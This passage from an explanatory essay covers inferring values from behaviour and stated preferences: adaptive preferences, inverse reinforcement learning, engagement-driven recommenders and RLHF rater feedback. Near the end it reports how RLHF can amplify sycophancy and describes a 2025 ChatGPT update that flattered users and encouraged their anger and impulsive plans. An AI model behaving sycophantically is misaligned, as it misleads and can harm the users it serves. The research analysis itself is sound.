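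In 1993 a US government panel that included Kenneth Arrow accepted that answers might show only approval of an environmental programme. According to Bishop, it saw inconsistencies like those in the Vancouver survey as "potentially a very damaging criticism" of the method. But it thought surveys could still be useful if they gave people plenty of information, reminded them of alternatives and checked whether they would pay more for a larger benefit.

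Even a survey that passes these checks can give a misleading total if people answer as citizens. For example, a village of ten households could build a footpath for 80 euros. Each household would get 5 euros' worth of use from it, or 50 in total, so the path isn't worth building. But if each household adds 1 euro for the good the path would do each of its nine neighbours, each answers 14 and the total is 140. The village then builds a path that costs more than it is worth to the people who use it. The extra 9 euros may be real gains if the villagers enjoy seeing their neighbours use the path, which would be sympathy in Sen's sense, but then they should also mind seeing their neighbours pay for it.

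### Learning to want little

A person may answer honestly, in private and as a consumer, and still ask for very little because she has never had much. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, an Indian public health institute surveyed people near Calcutta. According to Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did. Yet widows were particularly deprived in nutrition and health. Sen concluded that they had quietly accepted their deprivation.

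The figures alone don't show this. Some of the widows may have felt ill but been ashamed to say so to the people asking. Nussbaum also notes that people who are used to care become unusually discontented when it stops, so the widowers may have complained more because they had lost their wives' help. A medical examination could have shown how ill each group was, but not how much the widows wanted to be well.

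In his Cambridge lectures, Sen explained that a person who expects disappointment may not dare to want something, even if she would value it on "serious and fearless reflection".

Philosophers call desires that shrink in this way adaptive preferences. The term comes from Jon Elster, whose essay "Sour grapes" appeared in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Bernard Williams. The title refers to the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A planner who aims only to satisfy preferences would see no harm in keeping the grapes from the fox, even though the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

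Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm worker prefers the countryside, moves to a city and comes to prefer the city. If he moves back and soon prefers the countryside again, he is probably adapting to wherever he lives. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something about it. The test isn't perfect, because addiction can also make a change of preference permanent.

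Adaptation also differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. Elster thought that adaptation happens without the person intending it, and that we can't detect it from her preferences alone. But if she knows that she is free to have something or refuse it, her wish for it can't be mere resignation.

People can therefore become less satisfied as their lives improve. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found that they were more frustrated about promotion in the services where it was easier to get. One explanation is that soldiers with little chance of promotion had stopped hoping for it. A general who judged the promotion systems by soldiers' satisfaction would have preferred the one that gave them less chance of promotion.

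Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too much. A short man who gives up his dream of playing professional basketball has adapted to what he can get, and is probably better off for it. She thinks the widows' case is different because people have a right to adequate food and health care, but not to a career in basketball. So to identify the harmful cases, we need a view about which things matter, as well as knowing how a desire arose.

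Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of themselves as malnourished, and apparently felt no anger about their situation. After a government education programme, they began to protest to local officials and demand clean water and electricity. When she asked what had changed most, they answered, "We are cleaner now."

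The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. Pennington, in *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, compares Sen with people who want the government to nudge us away from fatty food because they think we don't really prefer it. In each case an expert claims to know someone's interests better than that person does. The danger is serious, because an official who can dismiss a poor woman's "I'm content" as a result of oppression can dismiss anything else she says whenever she disagrees with him.

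If we suspect that people have adapted their desires to their circumstances, the best answer is to give them more options rather than choose for them. If a village gets a clinic, a widow who says she is well can still stay at home. Nussbaum bases her reply on this idea. She wants governments to guarantee that people are able to be healthy, educated and politically active, and to let them decide whether to use those abilities. She mentions a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted having given up the veil, but strongly opposed a campaign to make all women wear it.

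People's later opinions then provide a check on the official. Nussbaum observes that women who have learned to read don't want to become illiterate again. Later opinions can also count against her own list of essential human opportunities, which includes living in contact with animals and nature. She admits that people seem to get used to having this contact or to being without it, and that this should make her less confident about including it.

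This answer doesn't remove all paternalism. Somebody has to decide whether to spend the money on a clinic or a temple before the villagers have tried either, and children can't refuse compulsory schooling. But leaving things as they are is also a decision about people's options, one the widows never agreed to.

### When words and choices agree

A statement can correct what we infer from a choice. In the fundraising experiment near Chicago, some people gave because they liked to and others because they hated to refuse. If a woman gives five dollars on her doorstep and later says she wishes the collector had never come, we know more than we could infer from her donation. A choice can also correct a statement, as when a widow who said she was well walks to the new clinic on the day it opens.

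It is tempting to think that the matter is settled when the two agree. Suppose we think at first that the donor is equally likely to enjoy giving or to hate refusing. With invented figures, 90% of people who enjoy giving donate when a collector asks, and so do 30% of those who hate refusing. Her donation raises the chance that she enjoys giving from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

An interviewer then asks whether she was glad to give, and she says yes. Suppose that 90% of people who enjoy giving would say this, and 30% of the others. If, within each group, donating makes nobody more likely to say yes, we can multiply the figures, and the chance rises to

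0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 90%.

But a woman who can't say no to a collector may also be unable to disappoint an interviewer. If every donor says she was glad to give, the answer adds no information and the chance stays at 75%. Similarly, a widow who says she is content and never asks for a doctor may do both because she has given up hope.

Statements and choices are therefore more useful together if people make them under different pressures. A researcher could compare what a man does in front of his neighbours with what he says in an anonymous survey, or ask the widow again after she has had a clinic nearby for a year.

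Even then, the motive may be uncertain. Suppose a woman votes in a secret ballot for an income tax cut worth 600 euros a year to her, and tells an anonymous survey that she thinks the tax is unjust. If she means it, she may have held this view since she was a student, or the 600 euros may have made the arguments for it more attractive. Her vote and her answer would be the same in either case. It would help to ask how she would vote on a cut that benefited only other people, and to see what she does if such a vote takes place.

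## What can an algorithm infer about values from behaviour?

Most companies that want to know what people want study their behaviour instead of interviewing them. A navigation app records the routes drivers take, and a video site records what people watch and for how long. Computer scientists have developed methods for inferring from these records what people are trying to achieve.

### Working backwards from actions

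In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives a number to each thing that can happen. A reward function for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. One for scrambling an egg is much harder, because the programmer has to decide how bad each splash on the stove is.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of what somebody did and looks for the reward function that the person was pursuing. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for this.

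Take Nadia, an invented driver who goes home from work every evening by the motorway or the coast road. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards she gets at each step of the journey, the simplest version of the method assumes that she maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The algorithm then searches for rewards that would make her actual route the best one.

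An app could also just copy what drivers do, but knowing the reward function lets it predict behaviour in new circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics, where researchers independently developed almost the same mathematics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues used the behaviour of Danish car buyers under the high tax to estimate what those buyers want. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

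The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and it improved the quality of route suggestions by 16–24%. An app can suggest a flatter route even if its reward function doesn't show why people avoid hills.

### Why several rewards fit one route

Suppose Nadia always takes the coast road. A reward of 1 for the coast road and 0 for the motorway explains this, but so does a reward of zero for everything, because then no route is better than the one she takes. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it adds no evidence about Nadia.

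Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains uncertain even with unlimited data. One source of uncertainty is that rewards can cancel out along the way. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each situation s, as long as it gives zero to any situation where the task ends. If an action a leads from s to s′, the reward R can become

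R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which behaviour is best. For example, let Φ be 5 in a fishing village on the coast road and 0 everywhere else. Nadia then gets an extra 5γ for arriving in the village. She loses 5 when she leaves it one step later, which the discount reduces to 5γ. Her route therefore can't show whether she enjoys reaching the village.

The other source is chance. Suppose that Nadia can't see from her office whether there is fog on the coast, that there is fog on half of all evenings, and that the motorway is worth 3 to her. Here are three possible reasons for taking the coast road:

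| What she enjoys | Clear evening | Foggy evening | Average with fog on 50% of evenings | Average with fog on 90% of evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| The driving | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The fog | 0 | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |

All three make the coast road worth 4 on average, so she takes it. After moving to a foggier coast, she will switch to the motorway if she likes the view, but not otherwise. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment may be almost completely wrong in another where actions have different consequences.

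For some purposes this doesn't matter, since an app that only suggests routes on the old coast could use any of the three. Watching Nadia in several places would narrow the possibilities, just as the detective learned more about Rosa by changing her situation.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

People don't always choose what is best by their own standards, so many algorithms use the logistic choice rule. It gives each action a a probability that rises with the exponential of its value V(a):

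P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b)),

where the sum covers every available action b. The number β measures how closely a person's choices follow her values. If β is zero, she is equally likely to do anything, and as β grows, she becomes almost certain to take the best option. With two options, the rule simplifies to

β[V(coast) − V(motorway)] = ln[P(coast) / P(motorway)].

If β is 1 and Nadia takes the coast road on 80% of evenings, the coast road is worth about 1.4 (ln 4) more to her than the motorway.

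But suppose she would rather take the motorway, which gets her home before her children go to bed. She takes it whenever she thinks about it, but on 80% of evenings she is still thinking about work and turns towards the coast out of habit. The record is the same, so the rule again makes the coast road worth 1.4 more, as if her habit were a desire. If habit takes over on only 20% of evenings, the rule correctly ranks the motorway higher and counts the other evenings as random mistakes.

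Social pressure causes the same problem. A woman who gives to nine out of ten charity collectors because she can't bear to refuse appears to value giving about 2.2 (ln 9) more than refusing. That figure may accurately predict how she will respond to the next collector, but it would be a bad reason for a banking app to start donating on her behalf.

The rule also can't separate β from the values, because only their product affects the choices. If β is 2 instead of 1, the same 80% means a difference of 0.7 instead of 1.4. An algorithm that uses one β for everybody will conclude that absent-minded people care less about things than careful people do.

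Economists often interpret the randomness differently. In their models, Nadia may choose the best route every evening, but for reasons the researcher can't see, such as a dental appointment near the motorway. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with medical decisions in mind. A doctor may withhold the usual drug because the patient mentioned an allergy that nobody wrote down. An algorithm with only the written record may conclude that the doctor made a mistake, or cares little whether the patient recovers. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest changes to the record that would make the decisions look optimal. This can show researchers where information may be missing, though the smallest change may not be the true explanation.

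### A reward and a way of planning

The logistic rule is an assumption about how people turn wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an algorithm could learn without any such assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. If p is the planner, R the reward and π a full description of what she does in every situation, then

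p(R) = π.

The algorithm observes only π and has to work out both p and R. Here are three pairs that explain why Nadia always takes the coast road:

| Planner | Reward for the coast road | Reward for the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Does whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Does whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes the coast road whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

In the first row she likes the coast road and chooses well. In the second she hates it and always gets her decisions exactly wrong. In the third she doesn't care about anything. The reversal in the second row works for every pair of a planner p and a reward R. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as if it were its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p with the reward −R leads to exactly the same behaviour as p with R.

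Watching Nadia for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm already knows what she would do in every situation. Her behaviour on a foggier coast could show whether she likes the view, but if she is wrong about everything, she will be wrong there too. Asking her doesn't help either, if we count her answer as more behaviour, because a woman who hates the sea and is wrong about everything will say that she loves it.

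When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning p and R into −p and −R takes only two minus signs, so the programs for the two pairs are about equally long.

The third row does even better by this measure. Any pair that explains Nadia's behaviour contains enough information to work out π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. "Do π whatever the reward is, and the reward is always zero" needs only a few words more than π, so it is among the simplest explanations of her behaviour, whatever she does.

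This proof holds only for programming languages in which steps such as adding a minus sign take little space, and somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proving it, that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if this argument fails, we still can't use simplicity to determine whether Nadia's reward is R or −R.

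Nobody believes that Nadia is perfectly mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her driving gives us no evidence against this idea, and that we reject it because of what we already assume about people. They call such beliefs normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People make these assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. The result therefore leaves open the possibility of learning preferences, but somebody has to tell the algorithm something about how people go wrong.

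### What the assumptions can and can't do

We can rule out the strangest explanations with a fairly weak assumption, that people do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random. Nadia then can't be perfectly mistaken, and she can't have a reward of zero for everything. But the assumption doesn't tell us whether the coast road is one of her mistakes, since people who manage most of their lives well can still have bad habits.

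Stronger assumptions give more definite answers, which may be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how much error the usual models of behaviour can tolerate, and noted that these models are known to be wrong in most applications. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of their results: the logistic rule is sure to lead to the right decisions only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Nadia meets this condition if habit takes over on 20% of evenings, but not if it does on 80%.

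More data doesn't solve this. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), an algorithm with the wrong model of behaviour can still find a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's. Data from a thousand more evenings would only strengthen the algorithm's inference that Nadia loves the coast road.

Schwarzer and colleagues propose training a program to predict the goal behind a piece of behaviour, using examples for which the goal is already known, including clumsy attempts. This method doesn't need a model of how people behave. They prove that, with enough data, it gives the best possible estimates, provided that new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples. On robotics tasks, it inferred goals from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

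Learning from examples with known goals gets round Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the goals supply information that behaviour alone can't. It suits tasks where an experimenter can set the goal, such as moving an object to a chosen spot. But nobody can set how much Nadia values an evening with her children and then watch how she drives. Somebody would have to decide what she really wants in each example, and the program would learn that person's judgement.

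*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's way of choosing stays the same, and considers people who are still learning. If Nadia has just moved to the area, she may take the coast road a few times just to see what it is like. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes that behaviour also leaves an agent's beliefs about the world uncertain, as with the man who left his umbrella at home.

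### Crisps, salad and one more video

These problems arise in recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show people. Most rely on engagement, which means behaviour such as clicking, sharing and watching. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare them to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

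Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and it measures her benefit by what the reflective side wants. She watches one video after another. While she is still interested, a video is worth v to her on average, and it takes up time that would otherwise be worth W. After each video, there is a probability q that she is still interested. There is also a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next video, whether she is interested or not. The average number of videos she watches is

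T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her average benefit is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

The first part of T is the number she wants to watch, and the second is the number she watches only because she can't stop. If S would be negative, she stays away from the site altogether. These invented figures use v = 3 and W = 1:

| Videos on the site | q | p | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
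| Original selection | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Hard to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

She watches nine videos in both the second and third rows, but she benefits three times as much in the second. A company that knows only how long people watch can't distinguish the two. If it keeps choosing videos that are harder to stop watching, viewing time rises until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

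The company in this model wants its users to be happy, so its mistake comes only from treating viewing time as a sign of happiness. Real companies also earn money from advertising, which gives them another reason to keep people watching. Viewing time can also be a poor sign of happiness when people aren't acting on impulse. If a cookery site replaces one clear lesson with a long series of slow ones, people may watch more because the recipe takes longer to learn.

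Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay. If the woman in the third row says she wanted to watch five videos, the company knows impulse added four. Then p/(1 − p) = 4, so p is 0.8. Companies have far fewer survey answers than clicks, but even a small survey could show whether their content is more like crisps or salad.

The model has its own normative assumption that the reflective side is right. This is plausible for someone who meant to watch one clip and is still awake at three in the morning. It is less obvious for a student who planned an evening of lectures and watched football instead, since her plan may have been too strict.

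### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement on Twitter (now X) with users' stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which they would have seen without the algorithm.

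Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they thought it was political, they also answered questions about its political leaning and its attitude to the other side. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results for the most recent tweets varied.

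| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. A follower of revealed preference would conclude that they preferred the algorithm's selection. Participants said they preferred it only slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones. Engagement therefore seems to have been a weak guide to what people said they wanted in general, and a misleading one for politics. One possible reason is that the algorithm counted replies as engagement, and people may reply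 to a tweet because it makes them angry.

The answers may not be a perfect guide either, because some participants may have enjoyed angry tweets more than they admitted, and answering questions about twenty tweets is tiring. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large election survey. Because the study compared tweets at a single point in time, it can't show whether the algorithm changes people's opinions permanently. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months found no significant effect of their ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps.

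Milli and colleagues then ranked the tweets by what participants had said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the most points. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection. But almost all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection.

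The researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from for each person, so they couldn't tell whether people would have welcomed politer tweets from their opponents. They also tried a version that broke ties between tweets with equal points by favouring the less hostile ones. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The preference for less hostile tweets in this version came from the researchers, since the participants had rated the tied tweets equally.

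## What does human feedback on AI answers measure?

Recommender systems learn mostly from behavior that people don't intend as feedback. Companies that make chatbots also ask people directly which of two answers is better and use the replies to train the chatbot. Each reply is both a choice between two options and a statement of opinion, so it has the weaknesses of both kinds of evidence.

### From a click to a trained chatbot

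A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies often turn one into a helpful chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which goes roughly like this:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater reads both and clicks on the one she prefers.
3. The company fits a reward model to many thousands of such clicks. A reward model is a function that gives any answer a score.
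4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Step 3 usually relies on the logistic choice rule, the one that turned Nadia's routes into values. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded clicks most probable under this rule. Suppose that 60% of raters pick answer a and 40% pick answer b. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, the best-fitting scores differ by

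r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41.

In step 4, the company also limits how far the language model may move from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the ideal solution to this trade-off, in which an answer's probability after training is proportional to its original probability times exp(kr). Here r is the answer's score and k measures how hard the company pushes for high scores. If the model originally gave a and b equally often, it gives a in 60% of cases when k is 1, in 88% when k is 5 and in 98% when k is 10. A modest majority among raters can therefore lead the chatbot to give the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

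The method fits one set of scores to everybody's clicks. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, who may not resemble any real user. Some companies train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but in the setting the paper studies, the two approaches are equivalent.

### What one click may express

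Suppose a rater compares two answers about whether rent control works and chooses answer A. She may like its bullet points, be a tenant who agrees with its conclusion, or have noticed that answer B gets a date wrong. She may find A dull but choose it because the company's guidelines tell her to prefer answers that present both sides. Or she may be at the end of a long shift and have picked the longer answer without reading either. The company records the same entry in all five cases. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, adds that raters may answer strategically, to push the chatbot in a direction they favour.

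Some of these motives show up when several people rate the same pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two public collections of ratings. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness. Leaving out cases where nobody felt strongly, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read a sample of the disagreements and worked out likely causes, often more than one for each pair:

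| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

For a request about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is a mistake. The table is only a rough guide because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs separately, they agreed only moderately.

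Ordinary reward models' scores largely failed to reflect disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority's scores in HelpSteer2, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed on average by 1.57 points when raters agreed, and by 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

### Sixty against forty

If all raters are alike, a score difference of 0.41 means that each of them slightly prefers a but has a 40% chance of picking b on any one occasion. A company that believes this will treat the votes for b as noise and train the chatbot to give a.

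Now suppose that a flatters the user and contains a serious error. Sixty raters out of 100 enjoy the flattery, which is worth 1 to each of them. The other 40 see the error, which makes a worse than b for them by 10. If everyone picks the answer that is better for her, the split is again 60 to 40 and the fitted scores again differ by 0.41 in favour of a. But the average benefit of choosing a over b is

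0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

So b is better by 3.4 on average, but training pushes the chatbot towards a. If the 60 missed the error, and it would harm them by 10 as well, each of them is 9 worse off with a, and the average loss rises to 9.4.

More raters wouldn't show how much people gain or lose from a. If the 60 gained 10 from a and the 40 lost only 1, a would be better by 5.6 on average, but a million raters divided in the same way would still produce 60% and 0.41.

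Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. It covers anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as who she is, what she noticed or which question she thought she was answering. Their example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns from their ratings to leave the grants out. This spares most users a moment's irritation, but poorer students may never learn how they could pay for college.

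They proved that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it gets. They also showed that if the company compares all pairs of answers equally often, the usual method instead ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win. This is the Borda count, a voting rule named after the same Borda who studied elections in eighteenth-century France.

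The rule can put b first even though most raters prefer a. Suppose the company adds a third answer, c, a rambling version of b. The 60 rank a first, then b, then c. The 40 rank b first, then c, then a because of the error.

| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Now b gets the highest score, although nobody has changed her mind about a and b. The better answer wins here only because of which extra answer the company added. If the 60 all lied and said they preferred c to b, b's average would fall to 40%, c's would rise to 50%, and a would return to the top with its unchanged 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport what they think.

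They also found hidden context in real data. In a collection published by the AI company Anthropic, raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which question a rater was answering. The researchers tested reward models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these requests, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25% for one trained on both.

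Their remedy was to predict a range of scores for each answer and judge it by the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that some raters may strongly dislike. One version cut the 25% to 13% and was only slightly worse at identifying which answers raters found helpful. This method would penalise the flattering answer a if the low end of its range reflected the 40 raters' objection, but it would equally penalise a good answer that a minority dislikes for a bad reason.

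### Asking the same person twice

Later work has asked what extra information would separate the explanations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a further possibility, that many raters have no preference and click at random because the form doesn't let them say so. If 20 raters out of 100 always prefer a and the other 80 toss a mental coin, a gets 20 votes plus about half of the 80, which is 60 again. Their formulas give these results for the running example:

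| What the raters are like | Two different raters disagree | One rater contradicts herself when asked again | Raters say "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slightly prefer a, with noise | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60 always prefer a, 40 always prefer b | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 always prefer a, 80 have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

A company that collects one forced choice from each rater sees only the first column of figures. If it repeated some questions and added a "no preference" button, it would learn which row describes its raters. Depending on the row, the right response is to average out noise, offer different answers to people with lasting differences, or find out more when raters have no view. None of these columns shows that the 40 lose ten times as much as the 60 gain.

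Noise in people's choices can help with that. Under the logistic rule, someone who gains 1 from a picks it only 73% of the time, while someone who loses 10 hardly ever picks it. With enough repeated questions, a researcher could work out how much is at stake for each person from how often she picks each option. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of repetitions can stay fairly small. Each time the smallest difference in average benefit between two chatbots halves, a researcher needs only a fixed number of extra repetitions per person and task to rank them correctly.

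Existing data rarely allow this. LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. The proof also assumes that a person's earlier answers don't influence her later ones. A rater who remembers her first click may repeat it to seem consistent, and a mild preference will then look like a strong one.

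The losses can be large when each person makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues studied this case, measuring benefit on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if people pick the better answer 99% of the time when the difference is as large as possible, there are populations for which no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average benefit. The usual method can do far worse when the company also keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much today's chatbots lose.

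### Which features raters reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the answers that raters picked in seven public collections of feedback. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a small neural network to describe each difference with about four features out of a possible 32. A language model put the features into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being picked over another answer of the same length.

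| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's ratings | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Anthropic's ratings | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
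| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |

The last row probably reflects raters rejecting irrelevant answers rather than a political preference. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. About three quarters of the raters in that collection also place themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model fitted to these clicks could still learn to score sustainability lower, even in answers where it is relevant, such as advice on insulating a house.

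The features that feedback reflects also depend on the answers people can choose from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, which differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values. Raters in PRISM could show that they disliked evasive answers, but they had much less opportunity to show which values they held, because the values expressed in the answers didn't differ much.

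Companies often combine collections of human feedback that conflict. Flippant jokes help an answer on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic's raters mostly preferred answers that deflect unethical requests, while visitors to LMArena mostly voted for whichever chatbot complied. A visitor who votes this way may want the forbidden content or may be testing how easily the chatbot can be made to comply.

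When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on 1,000 of the LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (random guessing scores 25%), with no loss on the other tests. This repair takes little effort and is effective, and it works by replacing the visitors' preferences with the researchers' judgement.

These features correlate with winning, but may not be the raters' reasons. Predictions based on all of them together achieve about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature the method picked out for that pair. For features chosen at random from those absent from the pair, the figure was 33%. So the method often finds something that raters would recognise as a reason, but it also misses a lot.

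### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The chatbot also encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

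OpenAI trains its models with reward signals for several things, including accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell how much the thumbs signal alone contributed to the sycophancy.

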